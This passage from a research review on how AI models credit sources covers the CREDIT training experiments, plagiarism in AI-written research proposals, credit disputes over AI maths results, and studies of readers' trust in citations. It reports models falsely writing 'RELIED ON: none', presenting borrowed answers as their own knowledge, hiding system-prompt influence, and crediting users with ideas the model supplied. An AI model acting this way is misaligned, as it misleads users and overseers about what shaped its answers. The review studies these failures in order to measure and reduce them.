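This objection is weaker against Zhou and colleagues' results. Their prompt asked for a line stating what the answer relied on, so saving space was no reason to omit the suggestion. A user also normally sees one response, not sixteen, and "RELIED ON: none" is false when the suggestion changed the answer.

### How CREDIT works

The training uses a model's own answers and needs no human labels:

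1. The model answers a question with a piece of information in its input and adds the "RELIED ON" line.
2. It answers the same question four times without the information, which shows whether the information was influential.
3. A program corrects only the "RELIED ON" line. If a user's suggestion was influential, the new line names it and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". If it was not, the line reads "none".
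4. The model trains on the corrected responses, with up to two non-influential examples for each influential one.

Zhou and colleagues used four kinds of information: user suggestions, retrieved passages, results from tools such as web search, and answers from another AI. They trained Qwen3-8B on 27,498 examples. The table shows its results for user suggestions on 105 new trivia questions.

| | Balanced accuracy | Influential suggestions omitted | Non-influential suggestions credited |
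|---|---|---|---|
| **Untrained** | 0.49 | 100% | 1% |
| **Prompted to name only what changed the answer** | 0.51 | 96% | 3% |
| **Trained to admit influence in its reasoning** | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| **CREDIT with shuffled labels** | 0.50 | 78% | 22% |
| **CREDIT** | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |

Two more CREDIT runs scored 0.87 and 0.90. The training barely changed how often the model answered correctly. The version trained with shuffled labels learned to write the same kinds of lines but not when to use them, so the improvement came from the labels. Three other open models also improved, to between 0.85 and 0.90. On the 1,708 questions used for the frontier models, Qwen3-8B rose from 0.53 to 0.79. It scored higher than every frontier model, but those models were only prompted, while Qwen3-8B was trained for the task.

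The score of 0.86 makes the task look easier than it is. A simple rule, crediting the user whenever the answer matches the suggestion, scores between 0.76 and 0.89 on the answers of the three main CREDIT models. It does well because a model rarely gives the suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion caused that answer. Users learn nothing from the rule, since they can already see whether the answer matches.

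A better test includes only answers that agree with the suggestion, where the rule is no better than guessing. On this test, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.77 on the 105 questions and from 0.52 to 0.74 on the 1,708. So the trained model had learned something about when its answers depended on a suggestion, but it was still often wrong.

### Why admissions stayed in the reasoning

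One comparison model was trained on the same examples, but with a sentence added to the reasoning whenever a suggestion was influential: "The user suggested X, and that suggestion is shaping my answer here". It learned to do this fairly well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.74 in its reasoning, but it credited none of the influential suggestions in its final line.

Zhou and colleagues had left the model's original final line in the training examples. That line read "none" in 59% of the influential examples, which could have taught the model to write "none". They therefore repeated the training without any learning from that line. The reasoning scored almost the same (0.73), and the final line still credited none of the 52 influential suggestions.

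It seems more likely that the model learned to write the reasoning and the final line separately. Training didn't reward it for carrying an admission from one to the other, and it already wrote "none" nearly every time before training. CREDIT produced the reverse mismatch. Models often draft the final line in their reasoning, and after CREDIT training the finished line contradicted the draft in 26% of the responses that contained a draft, up from 2%. Training only on the answer and the final line worked about as well as training on the whole response.

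In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between detecting an influence and disclosing it. They inserted words into questions. For example, adding "secretly" to a story about Jordan staying late to finish a colleague's report could change a model's view of Jordan's motive from being helpful to taking credit. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict whether an insertion had changed their answers, and the correlation between the predictions and the actual changes rose from near zero to over 0.66. The models still struggled to mention the insertions in their explanations.

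Cheah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward a model for mentioning an insertion if and only if it had changed the answer. The correlation between influence and mention rose to as much as 0.66. Zhou and colleagues tried a version of this reward without success, but about 79% of their training cases were non-influential, so a model could earn most of the reward by always writing "none". They acknowledge leaving out parts of the original method, including its balancing of influential and non-influential cases.

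### Borrowed answers presented as knowledge

After CREDIT training, Qwen3-8B still made 339 errors in 2,121 scored responses, about one in six. Of these, 197 were omissions and 142 were false attributions. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 of each.

In 32 of the 50 omissions, the model presented the borrowed answer as its own knowledge, and 18 of these answers were wrong. The reasoning typically argued for the suggested answer, making it look like a conclusion. One suggestion led the model to answer that an antitussive (a cough medicine) treats allergies, on the grounds that allergies can cause a dry cough. Such an argument is more misleading than a missing credit alone, because it supports the user's own mistake. Of the other 18 omissions, 12 involved information outside the user's message or in tags around the question, and six probably had the wrong influence label.

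In 48 of the 50 false attributions, the model gave credit for an answer it usually reached without help. The user then wrongly concludes that the model has no independent view and discounts an opinion that was usually right.

Both errors were more common when the model was unsure of the answer, which is when a user most needs its statements to be reliable. The model omitted 46% of influential information when one of the four reruns had also given the answer, compared with 29% when none had.

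### Passages, tools and hidden notes

Similar errors occurred with other kinds of information, though not always in the same direction. Given passages that argued for a wrong answer to a science question, Qwen3-8B before CREDIT training credited the passage in 98% of cases where it had influenced the answer, but also in 65% of cases where it hadn't. The substitution tests of citations found a similar tendency to credit sources that hadn't supplied the answer. CREDIT lowered the 65% rate to between 21% and 38%, depending on the run, and the model still credited most of the passages that had influenced its answers.

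Training helped only when it covered several kinds of information. A model trained on user suggestions alone learned to credit either the user or nothing, so its balanced accuracy at crediting tools fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

Prompts containing two sources with conflicting answers also remained difficult. On these, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.64 to only 0.75. When the influential source was another AI's answer, the two Qwen models credited it in just 8% to 9% of cases.

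CREDIT failed almost completely on notes in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model and that users usually can't see. When a note there stated a wrong answer as context, trained Qwen3-8B nearly always followed it, but disclosed this in only 2% of influential cases. None of the training examples included system prompts. This gap is serious because users can remember their own suggestions but have no such record of a developer's. In OpenAI's example of a developer who tells a model to oppose affirmative action, users would have no way of knowing about the instruction.

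Frontier models varied widely in how often they credited an answer key in the system prompt. GPT-5 credited it in none of the 8 cases where it influenced the answer, GPT-5 mini in none of 14, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 92% of 40. The key was labeled "for grading only", so some models may have treated it as confidential.

### Checking by asking again

Rerunning the question without a piece of information shows whether it changed the answer more accurately than the model's own statement does. A single rerun reproduces the influence labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, although this figure is somewhat optimistic because the rerun is one of the four that determined the label. A user can open a new conversation and ask the question without suggesting an answer. Rerunning is less practical for long inputs, since each source needs its own rerun, and users can't remove a system prompt.

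Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) automate a similar procedure in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*. Their system asks a question, removes whatever the model's explanation didn't credit, and asks again. The user sees only the second answer, which can't depend on anything the system removed. For Qwen3.5-9B on questions with hints, the correlation between what influenced an answer and what the explanation credited rose from 0.27 to 0.87.

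However, the system also removes useful information that goes uncredited. In Zhou and colleagues' trivia test, a correct suggestion from the user led untrained Qwen3-8B to the right answer on 93 of the 121 questions it usually got wrong on its own. The model almost never credited the user, so removing uncredited suggestions would have lost nearly all of these gains. CREDIT keeps the better answers and is meant to get the model to disclose where they came from.

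### Accepted and rejected suggestions

Asymmetric attribution would mean that models name the suggestions they reject more often than the ones they accept. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues report separate results for suggestions that changed the model's answer, matched what it would have said anyway, or were rejected. The table shows how often the "RELIED ON" line credited the user when the suggestion was wrong.

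| | Adopted because of the suggestion | Agreed anyway | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 mini** | 83% | 79% | 65% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 69% | 54% | 22% |
| **Nine other frontier models** | 30% | 15% | 0–7% |
| **Qwen3-8B with CREDIT** | 78% | 42% | 0–7% |

The models credited accepted suggestions more often than rejected ones. This looks like the reverse of the asymmetry in the invented answer about Nozick and Rawls, but the "RELIED ON" line records only what the answer depended on. A model that writes "It was Bobby Ewing, not J.R. as you suggested" has named the source of the claim it rejects, and "RELIED ON: none" is still correct. The score ignores that attribution and would penalize a model for repeating it in the final line.

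The experiment is therefore good evidence for half of the pattern, in which a model accepts a claim and states it without a source. It can't show whether models name the source more readily when they reject a claim.

The nine other frontier models credited 30% of the incorrect suggestions they adopted, but only 13% of the correct ones. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and the CREDIT model had similar gaps, of 16 to 19 points. This may be because a model can more easily support a correct suggestion from its own knowledge, and then present the answer as its own.

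Cornish and Rogers (2025) found a much larger difference in DeepSeek-R1's responses to 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases and a helpful one in less than 2%. Asymmetric attribution would produce this pattern, since the model would mention hints that conflict with its reasoning and use those that fit without mentioning them. The pattern isn't proof, because a model that could solve a puzzle alone had no reason to credit a helpful hint. The puzzles also have settled answers, so the model could treat a harmful hint as a mistake, and correcting a mistake usually involves mentioning it.

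Zhou and colleagues have published their models' outputs, so anyone could count how often the full responses mention the user's suggestion when the model accepts it and when it rejects it, though this would only cover questions about settled facts. To test disputed claims, an experimenter could have the user suggest Rawls's principle in one conversation and Nozick's in another, and tell the model which one to defend. The experimenter could then check whether "as you suggested" appears more often with the view the model argues against.

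## Borrowed ideas without credit: plagiarism in AI-written research

If a model states Rawls's principle without naming him, many readers can still trace it. A research method is harder to trace, especially when it is described in new terms. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked experts to find the sources of AI-generated research. About a quarter of the documents used methods copied or heavily borrowed from earlier papers without credit.

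### Looking for the original

In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues found that experts rated AI-generated research proposals as more novel than human-written ones. Those experts were judging novelty and feasibility and had no particular reason to suspect copying. Gupta and Pruthi instead told their 13 experts to assume that each document was plagiarized and to find the paper it came from.

Most of the proposals came from Si and colleagues' program, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The program retrieves papers on a topic, generates hundreds of ideas, expands the distinct ones into proposals and ranks them. It then searches for similar papers and discards any proposal that a model judges substantially the same as one of them. This step removes only about 1% of proposals. Gupta and Pruthi generated five proposals on each of 12 topics in language model research. The experts assessed three from each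 topic, along with 14 documents that other researchers had published as showcases: four of Si and colleagues' proposals and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole papers.

| Score | Meaning | Documents | Checked with the source's authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | The method matches one or two earlier papers step by step | 9 | 7 |
| **4** | Much of the method combines two or three earlier papers | 9 | 5 |
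| **3** | Similar to existing methods, but no exact match with a few papers | 16 | 4 |
| **2** | Slight resemblance | 14 | 2 |
| **1** | Completely new | 2 | 0 |

Gupta and Pruthi count scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism. They emailed the source papers' authors about every document that first scored 4 or higher, and adjusted the scores based on the replies. The table implies that 24 documents first scored 4 or 5. The source authors replied about 18 of them, which confirmed 12 scores at that level and lowered six below it. The confirmed rate is 12 in 50 documents (24%). Counting the six unanswered cases as plagiarism would raise it to 18 in 50 (36%). If authors had confirmed those six at the same two-thirds rate as the others, it would be 32%.

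The experts were evidently too suspicious in about a third of the checked cases. They knew the study's hypothesis and had instructions to find support for it. The checks with source authors correct for much of this, though authors may also be quick to see their own work in someone else's. On the other hand, the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources. With only 50 documents, the confirmed rate is compatible with a true rate between about 14% and 37%.

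The study had no human-written proposals for comparison, so it can't show that AI-generated research borrows more than human research does. A close match also doesn't prove that the model took the method from that paper, since researchers sometimes invent the same method independently. If the model did take it, it could have learned the method from the paper during training or found it there after the program retrieved the paper at the start.

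Some of the work chosen as showcases was unoriginal. Source authors confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for five of the 14 showcases (36%) and seven of the 36 new proposals (19%), a difference that could be due to chance. "DualDiff", a showcase paper by AI Scientist, closely matched an earlier paper on image-generating models. The system had run 20 rounds of searches for work to cite but had not found that paper.

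Research proposals would be a good place to look for asymmetric attribution, because they usually criticize existing methods before presenting their own. A proposal would show the asymmetry if it named the methods it rejected but not the source of the one it adopted. Gupta and Pruthi didn't make this comparison, but they published the proposals and the experts' explanations, so others could make it.

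### One method and three detectors

One proposal that Si and colleagues showcased, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", had a method that matched a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin and colleagues, who confirmed the score of 5. To estimate how unsure a model is, Lin and colleagues sample several answers to the same question and record the similarity of each pair in a table called the "weighted adjacency matrix". If the answers differ a lot, the model is probably unsure. The proposal calls this table a "resonance graph".

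The simplest detectors, such as the Turnitin tool many universities use, look for sequences of words that also appear in a collection of earlier texts. "Resonance graph" and "weighted adjacency matrix" have no words in common, so if the sentences around them are also new, the detector has little to match. Turnitin didn't identify the source of any of the 12 confirmed documents.

A second method compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings should have similar lists. A common measure of similarity between two embeddings *a* and *b* is

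*cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b),*

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Embeddings cope better with synonyms, but they reflect a text's subject and vocabulary as well as its method. Suppose the resonance proposal scored 0.80 against its source and 0.82 against ten other papers on uncertainty in language models. A tool that listed the five closest papers would leave out the source. OpenScholar, which combines embeddings of 237 million passages with keyword search, suggested four or five papers for each of the 12 confirmed documents and included the right one only once.

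The third method retrieves candidate papers and uses a language model to judge whether the proposal copies any of them. A model given both texts can often detect that a resonance graph and a weighted adjacency matrix are the same thing. But another model first has to write the search queries based on the proposal, and a search for "semantic resonance" may miss Lin and colleagues' paper. The proposal had passed this kind of check in Si and colleagues' program.

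To compare the methods on a larger scale, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers. The table shows how often two language models detected the copying.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| **Given the source paper** | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| **Searched for the source** | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| **Used parametric memory only** | 1.3% | 32.7% |

OpenScholar and Turnitin detected none of the 36 proposals on which the researchers tried them. For the search method, the detection rate is roughly

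*P(search finds the source) × P(judge recognizes the copying, given the source).*

If the judges were as accurate when they relied on searches as when they were given the source, the searches found the source about 58% of the time for Claude (0.513 ÷ 0.888) and 77% for GPT-4o (0.685 ÷ 0.890). Retrieval is therefore the weaker step. Every proposal in the test was plagiarized, so a judge that always answered "plagiarized" would have scored 100%, and the results don't show how often the judges would wrongly accuse an original proposal.

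Disguised plagiarism is also easier to detect when a proposal keeps the source's figures. "Contextual Horizons", one of the proposals that the search method caught, renamed every step of LongRecipe, a method for training models to handle longer texts. But it kept the LongRecipe paper's figures, including an 85% reduction in computation and one day of training on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Claude's comparison listed these matching figures as evidence of copying, evidence that would have been missing if the proposal had borrowed only the method.

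Detectors of AI-written text estimate whether a machine wrote a passage, usually from patterns in the wording, and don't search for its source. Gupta and Pruthi trained a simple detector that told AI-generated titles from human ones with 94.2% accuracy. Such a detector would flag an original AI-generated proposal as readily as a copied one, and it would miss plagiarism by a person.

### Tracing an idea to the training data

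A model can't look up where it learned an idea. Training adjusts the same parameters slightly for each batch of text, over billions of documents, and keeps no record of which document caused which change. When a user asks for a source, the model generates a likely answer, as it does for any other question. This often works for the veil of ignorance, because many texts mention it with Rawls, but much less well for a method that appears in one recent paper. When Gupta and Pruthi asked models to include citations in their proposals, the models typically listed a few well-known papers.

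Researchers can try to trace a model's output to its training data with influence functions, which estimate how the output would change if one training document had counted slightly more or less. This is close to identifying where an idea came from, but it takes too much computation for training sets of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, use a cheaper method, string matching. Their tool compares an answer with the full training data of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. For the largest version, that means 3.2 billion documents. The tool

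1. finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data
2. keeps the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer
3. retrieves up to ten documents that contain each one
4. merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by relevance to the whole conversation.

The tool measures how distinctive a stretch is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens. Five common tokens that each make up 1% of the training data give 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. Three rare tokens that each make up a millionth of the data give 10⁻¹⁸, so the tool ranks the shorter stretch as more distinctive. The search takes about 4.5 seconds per answer because the tool uses an alphabetical index of the data instead of reading through all of it.

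A match shows that the model's training data contained those exact words, but not that a matching document caused the answer. For example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found those words in several documents. The model could have learned the fact from any of them, or from others that word it differently. Liu, Blanton and colleagues also warn against treating matches as citations, since a document may contain the words without supporting the claim.

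Like Turnitin, the tool works less well when an idea is reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below another method at ranking the true source near the top. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many programs share. Tracing also requires access to the complete training data, which most AI companies don't release, so outsiders can't use it to settle a dispute about GPT or Claude.

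### Who solved the problem?

Credit can also disappear after a model has supplied it. In October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was browsing a website that tracks problems posed by Paul Erdős. One problem looked too easy to be unsolved, so he asked ChatGPT about it, and it pointed him to a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more (Howlett, 2026, *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*).

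According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke wrote that the ten Erdős problems had been "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers that already contained solutions. The people announcing the result left out this earlier work, although the model had named it. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Weil's post was taken down and that OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologized. By February 2026, AI had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to the "solved" column, mostly by finding existing solutions.

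The 2026 disputes concern new proofs, which makes the question of credit harder. On August 1, OpenAI published ten results by a model called Astra. The original announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, said the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes complaints about two of the proofs.

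One proof improved the best known limit on how tightly balls can fit together in spaces with many dimensions. It relies on an argument from a 2016 paper by the mathematician Stephen Miller and a collaborator, but the paper containing the proof presented the argument as original. Miller called this research misconduct. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

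The other proof showed that non-sofic groups exist. A group is a set with a rule for combining its elements, and a sofic group is one whose finite parts can be approximated by rearranging a finite set of objects. Mathematicians had looked for a non-sofic group for more than 25 years. Astra's proof combined a 2016 result by Gábor Kun with a 2019 result by Kun and Andreas Thom. It added a new way to match up the separate pieces that the 2016 result produces, so that the 2019 result could apply.

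The paper seems to have given credit from the start. On August 4, the Rényi Institute (2026), where Kun works, wrote that the manuscript explicitly named both results as its principal inputs. OpenAI didn't revise the manuscript until August 6, according to Weisstein in the online encyclopedia MathWorld. The problem was the announcement, which described a decade without progress even though two key steps had appeared in that time. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the ideas but that its "big PR machine" wanted to sound impressive. OpenAI later corrected the announcement's wording.

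People prepared all ten manuscripts with Astra's help, so the missing credit in the first proof can't be blamed on the model alone. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that attribution should reflect how a result was produced, and that claiming human authorship of an AI-generated proof would be misleading. Attribution of this kind tells readers who wrote the proof, but they also need to know whose ideas it uses.

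### When the work is unpublished

Researchers can cite earlier work only if they know about it. On September 8, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, by proving that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working privately on closely related problems using several AI models, including OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had learned of the approach from their work and whether their private Codex material had contributed.

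Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI said it hadn't accessed the two mathematicians' data while working on the proof. The company said it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but it considered this unlikely. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the two approaches appeared different.

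The timing doesn't settle the matter. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), OpenAI started on September 1, after hearing rumors that two of the prize problems had been solved, and had its result on September 5. Buckmaster first contacted the company on September 3, after it had started, but a rumor that a problem has been solved is already useful because it shows where effort is likely to succeed. De-identification makes the question about Codex even harder to answer, because it protects users' privacy by removing the names anyone would need to credit them.

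There is less doubt that both teams relied heavily on an earlier strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, as Quanta Magazine reports. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the pair the heroes of the story.

Thom has raised a similar concern about Astra. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI再爆惊天丑闻，窃走20年成果，顶级数学家怒了* (2026), he asked OpenAI whether his ChatGPT conversations about unpublished work had gone into the model, and the company said they had not. Outsiders can't check either denial without access to OpenAI's training data and logs.

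### Ideas credited to the user

A model can also credit the wrong person in the conversation. Suppose a user types "something about luck and fairness bothers me", and a chatbot replies, "Your insight is that fair principles are the ones people would choose without knowing their place in society." The chatbot supplied this idea, which is Rawls's, and credited it to the user.

Tuor (2026), in *Dead Cognitions*, uses the term "attribution laundering" for cases where a model does the thinking and then credits the user. Tuor argues that training on human ratings encourages it. A model might answer a muddled question by saying that the user is confusing two issues, or by saying that the user is "touching on a really important tension". Tuor expects raters to choose the second reply almost every time. Users then overestimate their own contribution, enjoy the conversation more and come back. They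 also become less critical, because people are less wary of a conclusion they think they reached themselves than of one a chatbot gave them.

Tuor's essay is an argument without measurements, so it doesn't show how often models credit users with ideas they never expressed, whether raters prefer this, or whether users come to believe it. Zhou and colleagues found that most frontier models rarely credited a user's suggestion that hadn't affected the answer, but in their experiment, unlike in the cases that concern Tuor, the user had made the suggestion.

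Tuor wrote the essay with Claude, which is listed as an author, and had Claude color each passage according to who had contributed the idea. The published prompts show three corrections to this coloring. Claude had credited Tuor with noticing a gap in the existing research that Claude itself had found, marked part of its own literature review as shared, and failed to credit Tuor with the idea of using colors. The first two errors favored the user, but three errors are far too few to show a tendency, and Tuor admits to being unsure where to draw the line between the two contributions.

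A proper test would be fairly easy with chat logs, because they record who said what first. Researchers could collect every "as you noted" and "your insight" in a set of conversations and check whether the user had expressed the idea earlier. They could then ask users which ideas were their own, to see whether false credit changes what people remember.

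## What readers trust and what they check

The harm from missing or misleading sources depends on how readers use sources. Links seem to make people trust an AI answer slightly more, although few people open them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, measured the effect on trust in an experiment with 4,927 American adults. Neither they nor the other researchers in this area varied whether the links were attached to claims the answer accepted or claims it rejected, so the results don't show how asymmetric attribution affects readers.

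### The same answers with and without links

In January 2024, Li and Aral collected Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. They showed the same nine texts to six groups of participants. One group saw the plain AI answers, another saw them with clickable links, and a third saw the text presented as an ordinary search result. The other three saw the text with an explanation of how AI search works, with the share of users who had supposedly found it helpful, or with colored highlights marking how certain the statements were.

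Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a scale from 1 to 7. The trust score is the average of these five ratings, with the bias rating reversed. They also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend. The table compares each group with the one that saw the plain AI answers.

| | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
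|---|---|---|
| **Links** | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| **Ordinary search result** | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| **Explanation** | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| **Helpfulness ratings** | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| **Certainty highlights** | −0.16 | −0.18 |

A gain of 0.09 points is small, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. It is also less certain than it appears in the main analysis, because that analysis treats each person's nine ratings as independent. When Li and Aral randomly reshuffled the group assignments 500 times, about 3% of the shuffles produced an effect at least this large.

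On seven of the questions, Li and Aral also replaced one link in some of the answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. They conclude that links create trust "even when they are hallucinated, invalid or broken". But they never replaced more than one link in an answer, so the test supports only the narrower conclusion that one bad link does little to reduce trust. The result for irrelevant links rests on two questions and is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.14 points in trust to a gain of 0.12.

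One of Google's own mistakes is a better example. Its answer on how governments fight inflation included higher spending and lower taxes, which fight deflation, and it cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links clearly raised trust in this answer, even though readers could have spotted the error from the article's title alone.

Most participants probably didn't check the sources. People who saw links made about one extra click for every three answers and spent six seconds longer on each answer, and both differences shrank as they worked through the nine questions.

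### Relevant, random and irrelevant citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), about 300 people asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or random. The relevant citations were pages that Google returned for the finished answer, so ChatGPT hadn't used them to write it. The random ones came from other participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and participants had to hover over it to see the web address.

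Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance.

Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is weak. In their main analysis, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random ones raised it by 0.27 points less, or about 0.13 points. By a rough calculation, chance could explain a gain as small as the one from random citations.

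The gap in trust between relevant and random citations is also odd, because the two kinds looked identical until someone hovered over them, and participants did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers (10%). To explain the whole gap, each check would have had to lower trust by about 2.7 points. But answers whose random citations were checked averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all cited answers. Much of the gap probably comes from chance differences between the two groups of people, since this analysis also treats each person's repeated ratings as independent.

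Participants who checked citations trusted the answers less. Ding and colleagues draw on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting people means not monitoring them, and suggest that skeptical participants were more likely to check. Checking could also have lowered trust by revealing bad citations, and the study can't separate the two explanations. Seeing a random citation didn't noticeably reduce trust in later answers.

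A much larger dataset also suggests that people reward citations without examining them. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes from people who had asked a question and compared the answers of two anonymous AI search systems. They modeled the votes roughly as

*P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s + βd)),*

where *s* is the difference in the models' general strength and *d* is the difference in the number of citations, in standard deviations. They estimated β at 0.21. If two models are equally strong, the one with a standard deviation more citations should therefore win about 55% of the votes.

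For about 800 conversations, a language model also judged whether each cited page supported its claim. The coefficient for winning votes was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. These are correlations, and longer answers also won more votes, perhaps because they were more informative. But a company that trained a model on such votes could reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

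### When labels make no clear difference

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) found that people who saw source icons below a chatbot's answer didn't trust it significantly more than people who saw the answer alone. They showed 5,151 Americans a screenshot of one answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots had source icons, some had a statement of the chatbot's confidence, and some had neither.

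This doesn't contradict Li and Aral. Only about 520 people saw source icons alone, and a sample of that size would usually fail to show an effect as small as the one Li and Aral found. Participants also couldn't click the icons.

Warren and colleagues' results show why readers need outside help. Half of the answers were wrong, some dangerously so, including one that recommended starting a drug at 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Yet participants rated wrong answers 3.63 out of 5 for accuracy on average, compared with 3.78 for correct ones.

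Showing readers the evidence itself may lower their trust, the opposite of the effect of showing links. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that breaks an answer about research papers into claims and displays the evidence for each. Unlike a link, which only suggests that evidence exists, this display also shows where evidence is missing. The 26 participants trusted the language model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, by 0.44 standard deviations. Their reliance on its answers didn't change significantly, perhaps because they were short of time.

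### What people say they do and what they click

In surveys, most people say they check AI answers. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults, and Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 who use AI at least monthly. For its *Generative AI and news report 2025*, the Reuters Institute asked people in several countries how often they click the links in AI search answers.

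Records of behavior show much less checking. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) recorded 12 students judging the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots.

| | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
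| **Warren and colleagues** | Say they verify answers some of the time | 95% |
| **Kelley and colleagues** | Say they check at least some of the time | About 75% |
| **Reuters Institute** | Say they always or often click links in AI search answers | 33% |
| **Ouyang and Narechania** | Click rate for ChatGPT's references, the highest of the nine | About 12% |
| **Pew Research Center** | Visits to a page with an AI summary that led to a click on one of its sources | 1% |

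The figures conflict less than they seem to. Someone who checks one answer in 50 can truthfully say they check some of the time. Many searches, such as one for a shop's opening hours, don't need checking. People also check without using the links. The most common method in Warren and colleagues' survey was to look for more information online.

Pew Research Center probably missed some clicks. Its researchers counted clicks on only the first three links in each summary, and they identified those links by repeating people's March searches in April, when the links may have changed. But even if the true click rate were several times higher than Pew's figure, it would still be low.

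People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports the same rates and warns that they can't show whether the summaries caused the difference. Summaries appear more often for long searches and questions, and those searches may lead to fewer clicks even without a summary.

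In 2026, only 4% of respondents in 27 markets said they always or often click from a chatbot to the original source, according to The Decoder's *more people get news from ai chatbots but trust remains low*. The figure is low partly because most of those respondents don't get news from chatbots. In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), a researcher says 10% had done so in the past week. If all the regular clickers were in that group, they would make up about 40% of it.

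*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of 192 users, found that they often verified answers that were important to their work or personal lives but usually accepted everyday ones. This is sensible, since checking takes time, but even experts may not check thoroughly when others rely on them to do so. In a small survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they don't thoroughly check a paper's references.

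### Does a source make a claim more believable?

The chatbot experiments varied the sources for a whole answer, so they can't show whether a source changes belief in the particular claim it accompanies. Older research on human writing tested this more directly. In 2017, the psychologists Adam Putnam and Rebecca Phelps showed people true and false trivia claims, some followed by an academic citation. Across six experiments, the citations raised belief by about 0.13 standard deviations, even though readers couldn't look up the sources.

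Journalism research has produced similar results. In 1998, S. Shyam Sundar had 48 people read online news stories with and without quoted sources. They rated the stories with quotations as more credible and of higher quality.

These results seem to contradict Latour's view that naming the author weakens a claim, but the form of the attribution may explain the difference. A citation makes a claim look better supported, while "Dr Schally has claimed" withdraws the writer's own support. If so, readers could believe a claim more when a link follows it and less when a name precedes it.

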